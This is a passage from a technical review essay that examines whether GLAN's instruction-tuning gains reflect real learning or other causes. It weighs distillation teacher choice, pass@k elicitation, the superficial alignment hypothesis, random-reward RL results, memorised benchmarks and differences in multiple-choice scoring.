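| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.8 | 66.6 | 67.4 | 68.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 29.7 | 30.4 | 33.3 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.5 | 77.9 | 78.4 | 79.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34.6 | 33.8 | 35.9 | 38.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 produced the worst or nearly the worst student in every row. The difference was largest for the smallest student and barely larger than chance would produce for Qwen2.5-3B. A teacher from the student's own model family wasn't always better either. The Gemma student learned more from Llama-3.1-8B than from the much larger Gemma-2-27B, and the Llama student learned more from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics than from a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

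Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's students often repeated themselves without reaching an answer, much like Ren and colleagues' smallest student. Too little training may be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues trained their students on about 20,000 examples in total, roughly as many as in Ren and colleagues' one-epoch run, in which transfer was still weak. Training for eight epochs might have helped the larger students, though it didn't fix the problem in Ren and colleagues' smallest one.

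For the last column of the table, a small model called a router predicts which teacher would give the best answer to each problem. Zhang and colleagues trained it on examples scored by

reward = 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × learnability

In mathematics, quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Learnability is the average log probability that the student assigns to the answer's tokens. The method rescales both across the teachers before combining them. Leaving out quality hurt the students more than leaving out learnability. This fits Alemohammad and colleagues' finding that predictability alone is a weak indicator of which text will help.

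The router sent most problems to teachers that write short solutions. When Zhang and colleagues reassigned the long-trace models' problems to the specialized Qwen model, which could solve only 7.4% of them, the 3-billion-parameter student's average fell by 1.3%. A small student therefore seems to need a very strong teacher mainly for the few problems that weaker teachers can't solve.

Zhang and colleagues don't give the students' scores before training, so the table ranks the teachers but doesn't show whether any of them helped. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeats experiments from *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), which compared students only after training, and adds the students' starting scores. Those scores show that, in most cases, training on a teacher's solutions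 to MATH problems made the student worse at mathematics. These students, unlike GLAN's, were already instruction-tuned and had less to gain.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which the teachers scored at least 30 points higher than the students. For each task, a teacher with 14 billion or 72 billion parameters solved about 150 training examples, and the students trained on its correct solutions. The four students, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, had averaged about 43% before training. They averaged 67.5% with the smaller teacher and 68.0% with the larger one, a difference of half a point, although the teachers' own averages of 81.4% and 89.0% differed by almost eight points.

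The exceptions were tasks that the smaller teacher rarely solved. In one task, which asks for the closing brackets that complete a sequence, the smaller teacher solved 49 training examples and the larger one 90. A 1.5-billion-parameter student then scored 14% when trained on the smaller teacher's solutions and 49% when trained on the larger teacher's. Averaged over all four students, the difference was 18.5 points. It fell to 3.25 points when training used only the 44 examples that both teachers had solved. The larger teacher had helped mainly by providing more correct solutions. But this filter also removed the hardest examples, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of more solutions from the effect of harder examples.

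These students trained on BIG-Bench Hard's own examples, which are task-specific data by any definition, and the researchers used the known answers to discard wrong solutions. GLAN's developers had no answer key for their homework questions, so a weaker teacher's mistakes would stay in the data. The teacher's accuracy therefore probably matters more for GLAN than it did here.

### How GLAN beat the model that wrote its answers

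GLAN scored 80.8% on GSM8K, while Li and colleagues list 74.1% for GPT-3.5, which wrote GLAN's training answers. The 6.7-point difference is too large to be chance on more than 1,000 questions, which suggests that a student can do more than copy its teacher.

Part of GLAN's lead over GPT-3.5 may come from how the models were tested. Li and colleagues report a GSM8K score for the base Mistral 7B that is about seven points higher than the one Yue and colleagues report, and this difference is slightly larger than GLAN's lead. OpenAI also replaced the model behind the GPT-3.5 service several times, so the version in the table may not be the one that generated the answers in GLAN's training data.

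Another possibility is that the student averaged out its teacher's mistakes. Suppose GPT-3.5 solves a certain kind of problem correctly 75% of the time, and its wrong answers are scattered over many different numbers. A student that learned these frequencies could answer correctly every time by choosing the most likely answer. But GPT-3.5 could do the same, so random variation in sampling isn't enough to explain the student's lead. The student can improve on GPT-3.5's most likely answers only if GPT-3.5's mistakes vary from one question to the next, for example if it misreads one story about discounts but understands ten others. If GPT-3.5 makes the same mistake every time, the student will learn it.

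Students can surpass their teachers when the training data excludes the teachers' mistakes. In one of Kajitsuka and colleagues' tasks, the model must track five objects as people swap them. The 14-billion-parameter teacher scored 90.0%, and a half-billion-parameter student trained only on the teacher's correct solutions scored 99%. GLAN had no such filter, so its student would have had to average out the mistakes itself.

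GPT-4, which scored 92.0% on GSM8K, was also a teacher. It wrote the syllabuses and questions, so it decided what the student practised. It couldn't correct GPT-3.5's wrong answers, but its homework questions may have been clearer or easier than GSM8K's, in which case GPT-3.5 would have answered more than 74.1% of them correctly.

Much of GLAN's math ability may have come from its base model, Mistral 7B. Its developers haven't published its pretraining data, which could include GSM8K problems or many similar ones. MetaMath and WizardMath started from the same base model, used quite different datasets, and scored within about three points of GLAN, which suggests that the base model strongly influenced the result.

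GLAN's lead was also limited to easy material. The only other benchmark where it beat GPT-3.5 was ARC-Easy, by 90.7% to 88.9%. GPT-3.5 was ahead by 5.1 points on MATH, 7.1 on MMLU and 23.8 on HumanEval. This pattern fits the averaging explanation fairly well, since a teacher's mistakes are more often slips on grade-school problems than on harder ones, where it more often lacks a correct method. The pattern would fit equally well if GLAN's lead came from practice on school questions.

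A simple experiment would show how much GPT-3.5's answers contributed. Mistral 7B could answer GPT-4's homework questions itself, with a few worked solutions in the prompt, and then train on its own answers. If it still reached about 80% on GSM8K, GPT-3.5's mathematical knowledge would have been unnecessary.

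## What the base model could already do

Mistral 7B's GSM8K score before training on GLAN's data is based on one answer per problem, so it doesn't show how many of the missed problems the base model could sometimes solve. The model may have failed on some of them only because it sampled one bad step or gave its answer in a form that the scoring program couldn't parse.

### Counting correct answers over many attempts

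Researchers look for this hidden ability with pass@k, which allows k attempts per problem. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability p and draws each answer independently, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and pass@k is the average of this quantity over all problems. A model that is right on 10% of its samples solves the problem within 20 attempts with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

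Two models with the same single-answer score can have very different pass@k scores. Suppose one model solves every problem 10% of the time, while another always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 10%, but their pass@20 scores are 88% and 10%. Training could greatly improve the first model just by making its correct answers more frequent, but to improve, the second would have to learn to solve problems it currently never solves.

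Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, sampled 256 answers per problem from Meta's LLaMA-2 7B. At least one answer was correct for 97.7% of GSM8K problems and 72.0% of a 500-problem sample of MATH. With one answer per problem, the scores were 49.5% and 7.9%. From this, they concluded that the model already had the ability and lacked only reliability. Many researchers at the time still thought that strong mathematical ability required a much larger model or special pretraining.

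However, they sampled the model after fine-tuning it on 7,500 problems for each benchmark, rather than sampling the base model itself. The single-answer scores match those they list for training on problems that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from the benchmark's training examples. They defend this choice by citing earlier work in which supervised fine-tuning added no capabilities, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

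When they increased the training set to 960,000 problems for GSM8K and 480,000 for MATH, the single-answer scores rose to 82.6% and 40.6%, while pass@256 barely changed. To explain the gain, they assumed that a model solves an s-step problem with probability aˢ, where a is its accuracy on a single step. Their estimate of a on GSM8K rose from 78.9% to 94.2%, which would raise the chance of solving a four-step problem from 39% to 79%. Whether this counts as elicitation is partly a matter of definition. The student gained few problems that it couldn't have solved in 256 attempts, but by this estimate it makes about a quarter as many mistakes per step, so it has become better at arithmetic in the ordinary sense.

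Lucky guesses also inflate pass@k when k is large. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 50 and a model guesses at random, 256 guesses will include the right one 99.4% of the time. On a four-option question, ten guesses will include it 94% of the time. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where Llama-3.1-8B reached the correct answer to an AIME 2025 problem through faulty reasoning, even without hundreds of attempts. GSM8K's answers are often small whole numbers, so the 97.7% probably includes some luck. Guessing matters much less on HumanEval, where a program has to pass several tests, so Codex's large gain from repeated sampling is better evidence of hidden ability.

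A low pass@k isn't conclusive either, because another prompt or temperature might bring out correct answers. Picking the best of 256 answers also requires knowing which one is right, so a user without an answer key could not get the 72.0% on MATH that Li, Wang and colleagues compare with GPT-4's 42.5%.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (2023) introduced the strongest form of the idea that fine-tuning adds little. According to its "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and later training "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning. The *LIMA* dataset therefore has only 1,000 prompts with responses, on varied subjects and in a consistent style.

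Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that the evidence came mostly from judgements of chat answers. They trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on the *LIMA* data and another on 1,000 GSM8K training problems. The *LIMA* copy scored 14.7% on GSM8K and the GSM8K copy scored 46.5%, although GPT-4o preferred the *LIMA* copy's answers 84.4% of the time. As they added more GSM8K examples, formatting errors levelled off after about 100, but reasoning errors kept falling.

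The model was therefore learning more than a format. But Li, Wang and colleagues also saw fewer errors per attempt while pass@256 stayed nearly flat, so falling error rates don't show that a model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

The best later test of the hypothesis replaces its vague terms with a quantity. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask how long a program must be to reach a given score on a task when it can use a pretrained model:

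C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program P for which score(P, θ) ≥ δ

Here T is the task, δ the target score and θ the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, and all of these count towards its length. The hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so each program researchers find gives only an upper bound.

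Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models taken from the end of their first pretraining stage. With no adaptation, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. Adapting the largest, Olmo 3 32B, with a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised its score to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and longer programs brought no substantial improvement. The researchers compress any text in the program with the model itself, so predictable text takes up little space. Even so, 545 bytes is far too little to teach arithmetic from scratch, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to score 72.2%.

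The hypothesis fits the smallest model less well. The pretrained version of SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, reached its best score of 58.4% only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. The version with its developers' full post-training reached 82.8%. That post-training included GSM8K's training data, which may explain the extra 24 points. The gap still suggests that a short program can't always recover everything that extensive fine-tuning adds.

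*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes a narrower test, which adapts only the model's final output layer and leaves a gap on GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that this method produces neither short programs nor high scores, and they see no reason to limit superficial changes to one layer. The gap is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning created the missing ability.

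### Eliciting an ability or creating one

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, offer a more formal way to draw the line. In this position paper from May, they write p₀(y | x) for the probability that the base model gives response y to prompt x, and q(y | x) for the same probability after training. They describe training as minimizing

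F(q) = average of E(x, y) under q + β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

The quantity E is low for responses that the training favours. KL is the divergence between the two models' probabilities, so β sets the cost of moving away from the base model. Physicists call a quantity of this form free energy. Its minimum is

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(−E(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training of this kind multiplies the probabilities that the base model already assigns. Suppose the base model is right 1% of the time, E is −1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and β is 0.2. The odds of a correct answer are then multiplied by e⁵, or about 148, and the model is right 60% of the time. A gain of 59 points can therefore come entirely from reweighting. If the base model gives a response zero probability, no amount of reweighting will produce it.

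SFT also fits this description as long as the teacher writes responses that the base model might have written. When the teacher's responses are nearly impossible under the base model, the required E grows without limit and the description no longer applies. The source of the training examples is therefore what matters, and Li and Liu reject the common view that SFT only imitates while reinforcement learning discovers. A much stronger teacher could give a student solutions that the student would never have found, so GLAN's gains do not count as elicitation just because it uses SFT.

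Their definition of elicitation and creation relies on accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviours in this set more likely, while creation changes the set. The budget is necessary because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. If a correct solution appears once in 10,000 samples, a model has only a 2.5% chance of producing it in 256 attempts but will almost certainly produce it in 100,000. The same gain could count as creation under the first budget and elicitation under the second.

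Li and Liu report no experiments and say that accessible support has no unique estimator. To measure it, a researcher would have to fix the prompt, sampling method, scoring rule and number of attempts in advance, then look for problems that the base model never solves in that many attempts but the student solves reliably. The researcher would also need to check the reasoning, since a lucky answer could misclassify a problem. Long solutions are especially hard to classify. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes 20 steps only about once in 1,250 attempts, even though it is capable of every step.

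A check that takes much less work catches some of the clearest cases. In a critique of recent reinforcement learning papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given worked examples or asked to reason step by step. Yue and colleagues' WebInstruct results pass this check.

### Gains from random rewards

Training can improve some models even when the feedback contains no information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra mathematical pretraining, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that normally rewards correct answers. The paper replaced this reward with worse and worse ones and measured the change on MATH-500, where the model scored 49.4% before training.

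| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random, with a 50% chance) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Their explanation starts with an unusual behavior of this model. Before the training, 65% of its responses included Python code, which it could not run, so it predicted the output. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, well above the rate for those without. Random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to more than 90%.

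Shao and colleagues used a prompt to force every response to begin with a sentence proposing to use Python, which raised the untrained model's score by 15 points, to 64.4%. That increase was about 70% of the gain from random rewards. The same opening lowered the scores of the Llama models and of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which did worse with code than without it.

It is less clear why random rewards should favour a useful habit. GRPO raises the probability of some answers and lowers that of others, and with random rewards these changes should cancel out on average. But GRPO also limits how far each token's probability can move in one round, for example to 20% up or down. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't rise by 20% without exceeding 1, so the limit only restricts its falls. Common habits would then become more common. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, whether scores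 improved depended on chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account on the grounds that the limit's effect is too small to explain the gains.

### Memorized test problems

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether the models could reproduce the rest word for word. The table shows each model's success rate in percent.

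| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems without seeing how they ended. It could no longer complete the problems on the two newest tests, as we would expect if it had memorized the older ones. Good mathematical reasoning can't explain how a model reproduces the exact wording of the missing part of a question.

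Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Accurate rewards improved it steadily, while random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best. They also found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowered its base models' scores. On MATH-500, much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only made up for the points lost to the template. They conclude that random rewards helped the model retrieve memorized answers, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism.

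But leaked answers can't explain every gain from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated problems in the style of GSM8K and saved versions of OLMo 2 7B from different points in its pretraining. One version, from early in mid-training, a late stage with more curated and task-focused text, initially scored 13.5%. Random rewards raised its score by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, four of which reached 59% or more. The effect varied widely across 12 versions from this stage, from an average loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three gained more than 10 points on average.

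Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. The best of 32 runs still raised the score from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem step by step. Without the instruction, the score never rose above 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from random tokens, so the successful runs must have strengthened a way of answering that the model already had.

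A base model's score can be a poor predictor of its score after training. The version from the end of the main pretraining stage scored 2.5%. After 500 updates with accurate rewards it averaged 82%, although no teacher had shown it a solution. Two other versions both started at 3.5%, but their best runs ended at 8.5% and 55%.

The October 2026 review *Checking the Checkers* lists contamination, the model's existing strength and the limit on updates as competing explanations. It leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models.

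### Why one model family isn't enough

Random rewards did little for the Llama and OLMo 2 models that Shao and colleagues trained, and sometimes made them worse. They repeated two published methods that needed little or no labelled data and found the same pattern, with strong gains on Qwen and often none on other models. In the February 2026 revision of the abstract of *Spurious Rewards*, they warn that large gains on Qwen may not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

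The clipping mechanism is specific to reinforcement learning, but the warning also applies to instruction data. If random feedback can add 21 points to a model's MATH-500 score, a similar gain after SFT is weak evidence of what the model learned from the teacher's text. Alemohammad and colleagues' experiments with self-generated text also gave better results for Qwen than for LLaMA.

Most of Ren and colleagues' results on transfer from mathematics come from Qwen3 models. Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorization in Qwen3, so the high scores on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 may be partly due to memorization.

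Results from a second model family need careful interpretation. If a method works on Qwen but fails on Llama, it may have exploited benchmark answers that leaked into Qwen's training data, or Llama may lack an ability that Qwen has. Researchers can investigate which explanation is true using models with public pretraining data, such as OLMo. GLAN's results come only from Mistral 7B, so they can't establish how much of the ability the base model already had.

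### Training without a pretrained base

Another way to rule out elicitation is to start with a model that has no abilities to elicit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set the weights of Olmo 3 7B to random values, and their best program then reached 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version. Their programs drew on MetaMath's problems, which derive from GSM8K's training split, so even with task-specific data, the model solved almost no problems without pretraining.

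A much larger synthetic dataset can replace ordinary pretraining, at least for small models. *It's All Training* (September 2026), from the AI company Pleias and several universities, presents SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. About 50,000 come from Wikipedia editors' list of important articles, and the rest cover law, medicine and chemistry. The developers also added cookery pages and a few other documents.

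They first fine-tuned two models on examples from a leading language model, one to write questions and one to write answers with reasoning traces. The question writer then produced about 100 questions for each passage. A program varied the question type, difficulty, language and kind of user, because a single prompt had led to repetitive questions. For each question, the answer writer received the original passage and a related one. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, so that the student doesn't learn to answer everything confidently.

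The developers trained a model with about 600 million parameters on SYNTH from random weights, with no separate instruction tuning. For comparison, they trained two identical models, one on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs from the web. These two couldn't give valid multiple-choice answers at first, so the developers fine-tuned them on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 multiple-choice questions. The SYNTH model still led by 16 to 17 points on average across 22 multiple-choice benchmarks and by 11 to 14 points across eight open-ended ones.

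The SYNTH model started from random weights, so its lead can't come from unused abilities left over from earlier pretraining. It must have learned the abilities behind that lead from synthetic text. But the models that wrote the corpus had all been pretrained, so their text could still have taught the SYNTH model what they had learned from the web.

The experiment doesn't isolate general transfer either, because SYNTH includes multiple-choice questions and arithmetic problems generated from about 3,000 templates. The student trained on these formats throughout, while the comparison models did so only briefly at the end. Reasoning traces explain little of the lead. A version trained without them scored 41.8% on the multiple-choice tests and 22.0% on the open-ended ones, while the full version scored 42.2% and 24.3%.

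SYNTH models did noticeably worse on benchmarks that test broad knowledge from the web, including ARC-Challenge. Their developers attribute this to the limited set of source articles. Most of the science knowledge behind GLAN's ARC-Challenge score probably came from Mistral's pretraining, since the base model scored nearly as well with worked examples in its prompt.

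## Practice on the format and type of the test

A model can have the knowledge that a benchmark tests and still score badly because it can't handle the format. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested base models on multiple-choice questions in two formats. In cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the text of each option. In letter scoring, the prompt also lists the options, and the model has to choose a letter. On ARC-Easy, the 2023 model Falcon-7B got 80.6% with cloze scoring and 25.3% with letter scoring, which is about the same as random guessing.

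Training can remove this weakness without adding much knowledge. Gu and colleagues also tested two versions of the open model OLMo-7B, the original and one from April 2024. The newer version raised the MMLU score from 28.3% to 54.4% with letter scoring, but only from 40.5% to 42.4% with cloze scoring. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that the developers had included instruction data in the newer version's pretraining. Even so, that version chose letters at random for roughly its first 400 billion tokens of training, while cloze scoring already gave better results.

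A student model can also raise its score by learning to stop after its answer, write out its steps, and read word problems as intended. If Priya reads 12 pages a day, the expected answer for two weeks is 168 pages, which assumes she reads every day. If 130 pupils travel in buses with 40 seats, they need 4 buses, not 3.25. A model that has practised thousands of such problems will follow these conventions, though it may have learned no new arithmetic.

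### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated how much of the apparent progress in base models came from this kind of practice. They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and split them at November 2023. From about that time, developers' reports began to mention instruction data in pretraining, or data mixtures chosen by their effect on benchmark scores. The researchers estimated each model's pretraining compute, C, as 6 × parameters × training tokens, and fitted this equation:

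A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

A is the model's accuracy and r is the accuracy of random guessing. The threshold cₑ is the compute at which scores start to rise above chance, and α is how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. The last term, ε, is noise.

The newer models outscored the older ones by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model for three epochs on the same practice data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 problems from MetaMath's dataset and Orca-Math. Afterwards, the two groups differed by about half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. The older models had gained far more, and some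 that had scored at chance improved by more than ten points.

The researchers also created the gap themselves by fine-tuning copies of older models on the same data for one epoch. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. Further fine-tuning of both groups removed that lead too.

Leaked questions are unlikely to explain most of the newer models' lead, because that lead depended on the format. The table gives the difference between newer and older models in percentage points. Only the letter-scoring differences before fine-tuning are statistically significant.

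| Benchmark | Cloze scoring | Letter scoring | Letter scoring after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

A model that had memorized the answers would probably do better in both formats. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models were better at multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily "know more".

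The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. MetaMath's dataset derives from GSM8K's own training problems, so the fine-tuning may have taught the older models real mathematical skills that the newer ones already had. The final scores would then be equal even though the newer models' lead had been genuine. In their analysis of causes, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate the part of the GSM8K lead that practice didn't explain at 0.0 points, but the standard error is 3.2, so a real advantage of several points remains possible.

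On some harder tests, the newer models kept part of their lead after fine-tuning. The lead shrank by 19% on MMLU-Pro and by 33% on the hardest MATH problems, and what remained was statistically significant on both. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that their practice data suited these tests less well, since MMLU-Pro has ten options per question and most of the practice questions had four. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. That supports their explanation, but a modest real improvement in the newer models would also fit these figures.

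### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Practice also changed the results on emergence, the pattern in which models score at chance up to a certain amount of compute and then improve sharply. Before fine-tuning, the older models' MMLU scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the pretraining compute of Pythia 6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times less and close to the compute of Pythia 410M. Scores also became much easier to predict, with a straight line against the logarithm of compute explaining 95% of their variation, up from 63%. The results on GSM8K were similar.

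Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that MMLU scores rose sharply even under a measure that gives partial credit for probabilities, although some critics had attributed emergence to scoring answers as simply right or wrong. Cloze scoring gave smoother curves, which again suggests that the letter format causes the sharp rise. A small model that jumps from chance to 40% on MMLU after instruction tuning may therefore have learned mainly how to give an answer it already had.

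### How scoring enlarged GLAN's gain on ARC

GLAN's 27-point gain on ARC-Challenge comes from comparing scores in different formats. Li and colleagues showed GLAN the options, let it write out its reasoning, and used rules to extract its choice from the text, as in *Orca 2*. They say that previous models were mostly scored using probabilities, but don't specify whether those models saw all the options. Their score of 53.9% for Mistral 7B strongly suggests cloze scoring, which doesn't list the options in the prompt. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) reports 54.1% for the same model with cloze scoring and 74.6% with the options shown. *Mistral 7B* (2023) reports 55.5%.

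Cloze scoring usually ranks each option a for a question q by a quantity such as

ln P(a | q) / number of characters in a

The division keeps options from winning merely because they are short. But the model still judges each option without seeing the others, which can make a question nearly impossible. Borchmann's example is a question that asks which item has the greatest mass, with "puppy" as one option. Puppy is correct if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if one of them is a horse. Borchmann had GPT-4o classify the questions, and it put 31% of ARC-Challenge and 21% of ARC-Easy in this category.

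The next table lists the ARC-Challenge scores, in percent, that Li, Borchmann, Gu, Yue and their colleagues report for the two models, along with the Mistral developers' figure.

| Scoring method | Mistral 7B | GLAN |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | 53.9–59.6 | Not reported |
| Letter, with options shown | 74.6–78.6 | Not reported |
| Written answer with steps | 74.2 | 81.1 |

On tests that require written answers, Mistral 7B's prompt included worked examples and GLAN's did not. On multiple-choice tests, GLAN scores about 2.5 to 7 points higher than Mistral 7B does when the answer options are in its prompt. On ARC-Easy there may be no gain. Li and colleagues report a rise from 79.5% to 90.7%, but Gu and colleagues measured Mistral 7B at 90.8% with letter scoring and five examples in the prompt.

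This problem mostly doesn't affect MMLU. Li and colleagues report 62.3% for Mistral 7B, close to the 64.0% that Gu and colleagues found with letter scoring and far above the 50.3% they found with cloze scoring. The base model's prompt therefore almost certainly included the options. GLAN gained only 0.6 points over the reported score, but would have appeared to gain more than 12 over the cloze score. The difference in scoring probably explains most of the contrast between ARC and MMLU that Li and colleagues attribute to worked steps, although it can't explain why GLAN improved on MMLU's science subjects and declined on the others.

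Worked steps may still matter. In some experiments on MMLU, Gu and colleagues found that prompts asking for steps raised the scores of instruction-tuned models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but slightly lowered those of base models such as Llama-3.1-8B. Instruction tuning seems to teach a model to use written steps well, and GLAN's student models may have benefited in the same way.

Scoring written text can also put a model at a disadvantage, because an extraction rule can miss a correct answer in unusual wording, while a comparison of probabilities always produces a choice. *Orca 2* tracked how often its rules found an answer and acknowledged that better rules could raise every model's score. GLAN's true score may therefore be a little above 81.1%, but the difference is very unlikely to offset the 20-point gap between the base model's cloze and letter scores.

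A test of both models with the same prompts and all three scoring methods is still missing. If GLAN beat Mistral 7B only when it wrote out its answer, the gain would come from the written steps. If it also had a clear lead with cloze scoring, that would suggest it had learned some science. To avoid underrating base models, Gu and colleagues recommend scoring them with both probability methods and keeping the better result, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows this rule.

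### How well practice explains GLAN's other gains

With ARC corrected, the evidence that GLAN benefited from practice on similar questions comes mainly from mathematics. Homework questions are much like the problems in GSM8K and MATH, where GLAN gained 37 and 23 points. They are less like the word sorting and logic puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard, where it gained under 5. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar contrast when comparing newer and older models. Before fine-tuning, the newer models led by 19.1 points on GSM8K and about 2.5 on BIG-Bench Hard. The gap between the best and worst models is narrower on BIG-Bench Hard, but the lead was also a smaller share of that gap, at 10% compared with 25% on GSM8K.

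This pattern fits the practice explanation, but general transfer would also produce it, since skills usually carry over best to similar tasks. The worked examples in the BIG-Bench Hard prompts may also have kept the gain there small. People judged how closely each benchmark resembles homework after seeing the scores. MMLU consists of exam questions, yet its score barely improved. Mistral 7B may already have handled its format well, but the practice explanation is hard to disprove if it can account for both large and small gains on exam questions.

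Li and colleagues offer some evidence against the practice explanation. GLAN predicted the text of the benchmarks worse than the other models did. Its loss on the GSM8K test split was 2.17, compared with 1.26 for Mistral Instruct, and its loss on ARC-Challenge was 4.03, compared with 2.32. They suggest that GLAN had not adapted to the style of any existing benchmark, which is reasonable as a point about wording. But GSM8K's solutions are terse and GPT-3.5's are long and chatty, so a student model can practise on thousands of word problems with GPT-3.5's solutions and still be bad at predicting the wording of GSM8K's own. The high losses make it less likely that GLAN imitated the benchmarks' text, but they are little evidence of whether it practised on the same kinds of problem.

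The adjustment that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose would be more informative. Mistral 7B was not among their 56 models, but half of the comparison already exists. MetaMath and WizardMath are versions of Mistral 7B trained heavily on GSM8K-style problems, and GLAN's GSM8K score lies between theirs. The remaining step would be to train GLAN on MetaMath's data and test it again. If it then scored about the same as MetaMath, GLAN's broad training would have added nothing on GSM8K beyond what direct practice provides. A clearly higher score would mean that the broad training had added something direct practice did not.

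### The case for broad practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who accept training on the test task, compare it to altitude training. The 1968 Olympics took place in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, and runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organizers did not ban such training, and other athletes took it up. Likewise, the researchers want to give every model the same preparation before comparing scores. This requires a lot of fine-tuning, and for many tasks nobody has enough suitable data.

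GLAN's developers could make the stronger defence that instruction data is meant to give models practice on common kinds of problem. Teachers set homework so that students get better at the problems they are likely to meet, and it isn't cheating if similar problems come up in the exam. Someone who needs help with a percentage calculation benefits from a model that has practised percentages, even if the base model could sometimes do them already.

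This defence works better for solving word problems reliably, which is useful outside a test, than for choosing the letter of the right answer, which mostly isn't because few people ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions. Homework may also be less common among real requests than in GLAN's data. In the ChatGPT conversations that Gudibande and colleagues collected, the largest group of requests was for a piece of writing.

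The defence supports the useful claim that a developer can make a small model much better at school mathematics without the benchmarks' own training sets. But it undermines the claim that the gain shows general transfer, because it justifies the training by its resemblance to the test problems. It also makes GLAN's lead over models with less of this practice a poor measure of which method teaches more. Li and colleagues moved partway towards the narrower claim with their 2025 caveat about exam-style benchmarks. They still say in their abstract that GLAN excels at "general instruction following", although its lead on IFEval was small.

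## Leakage that decontamination misses

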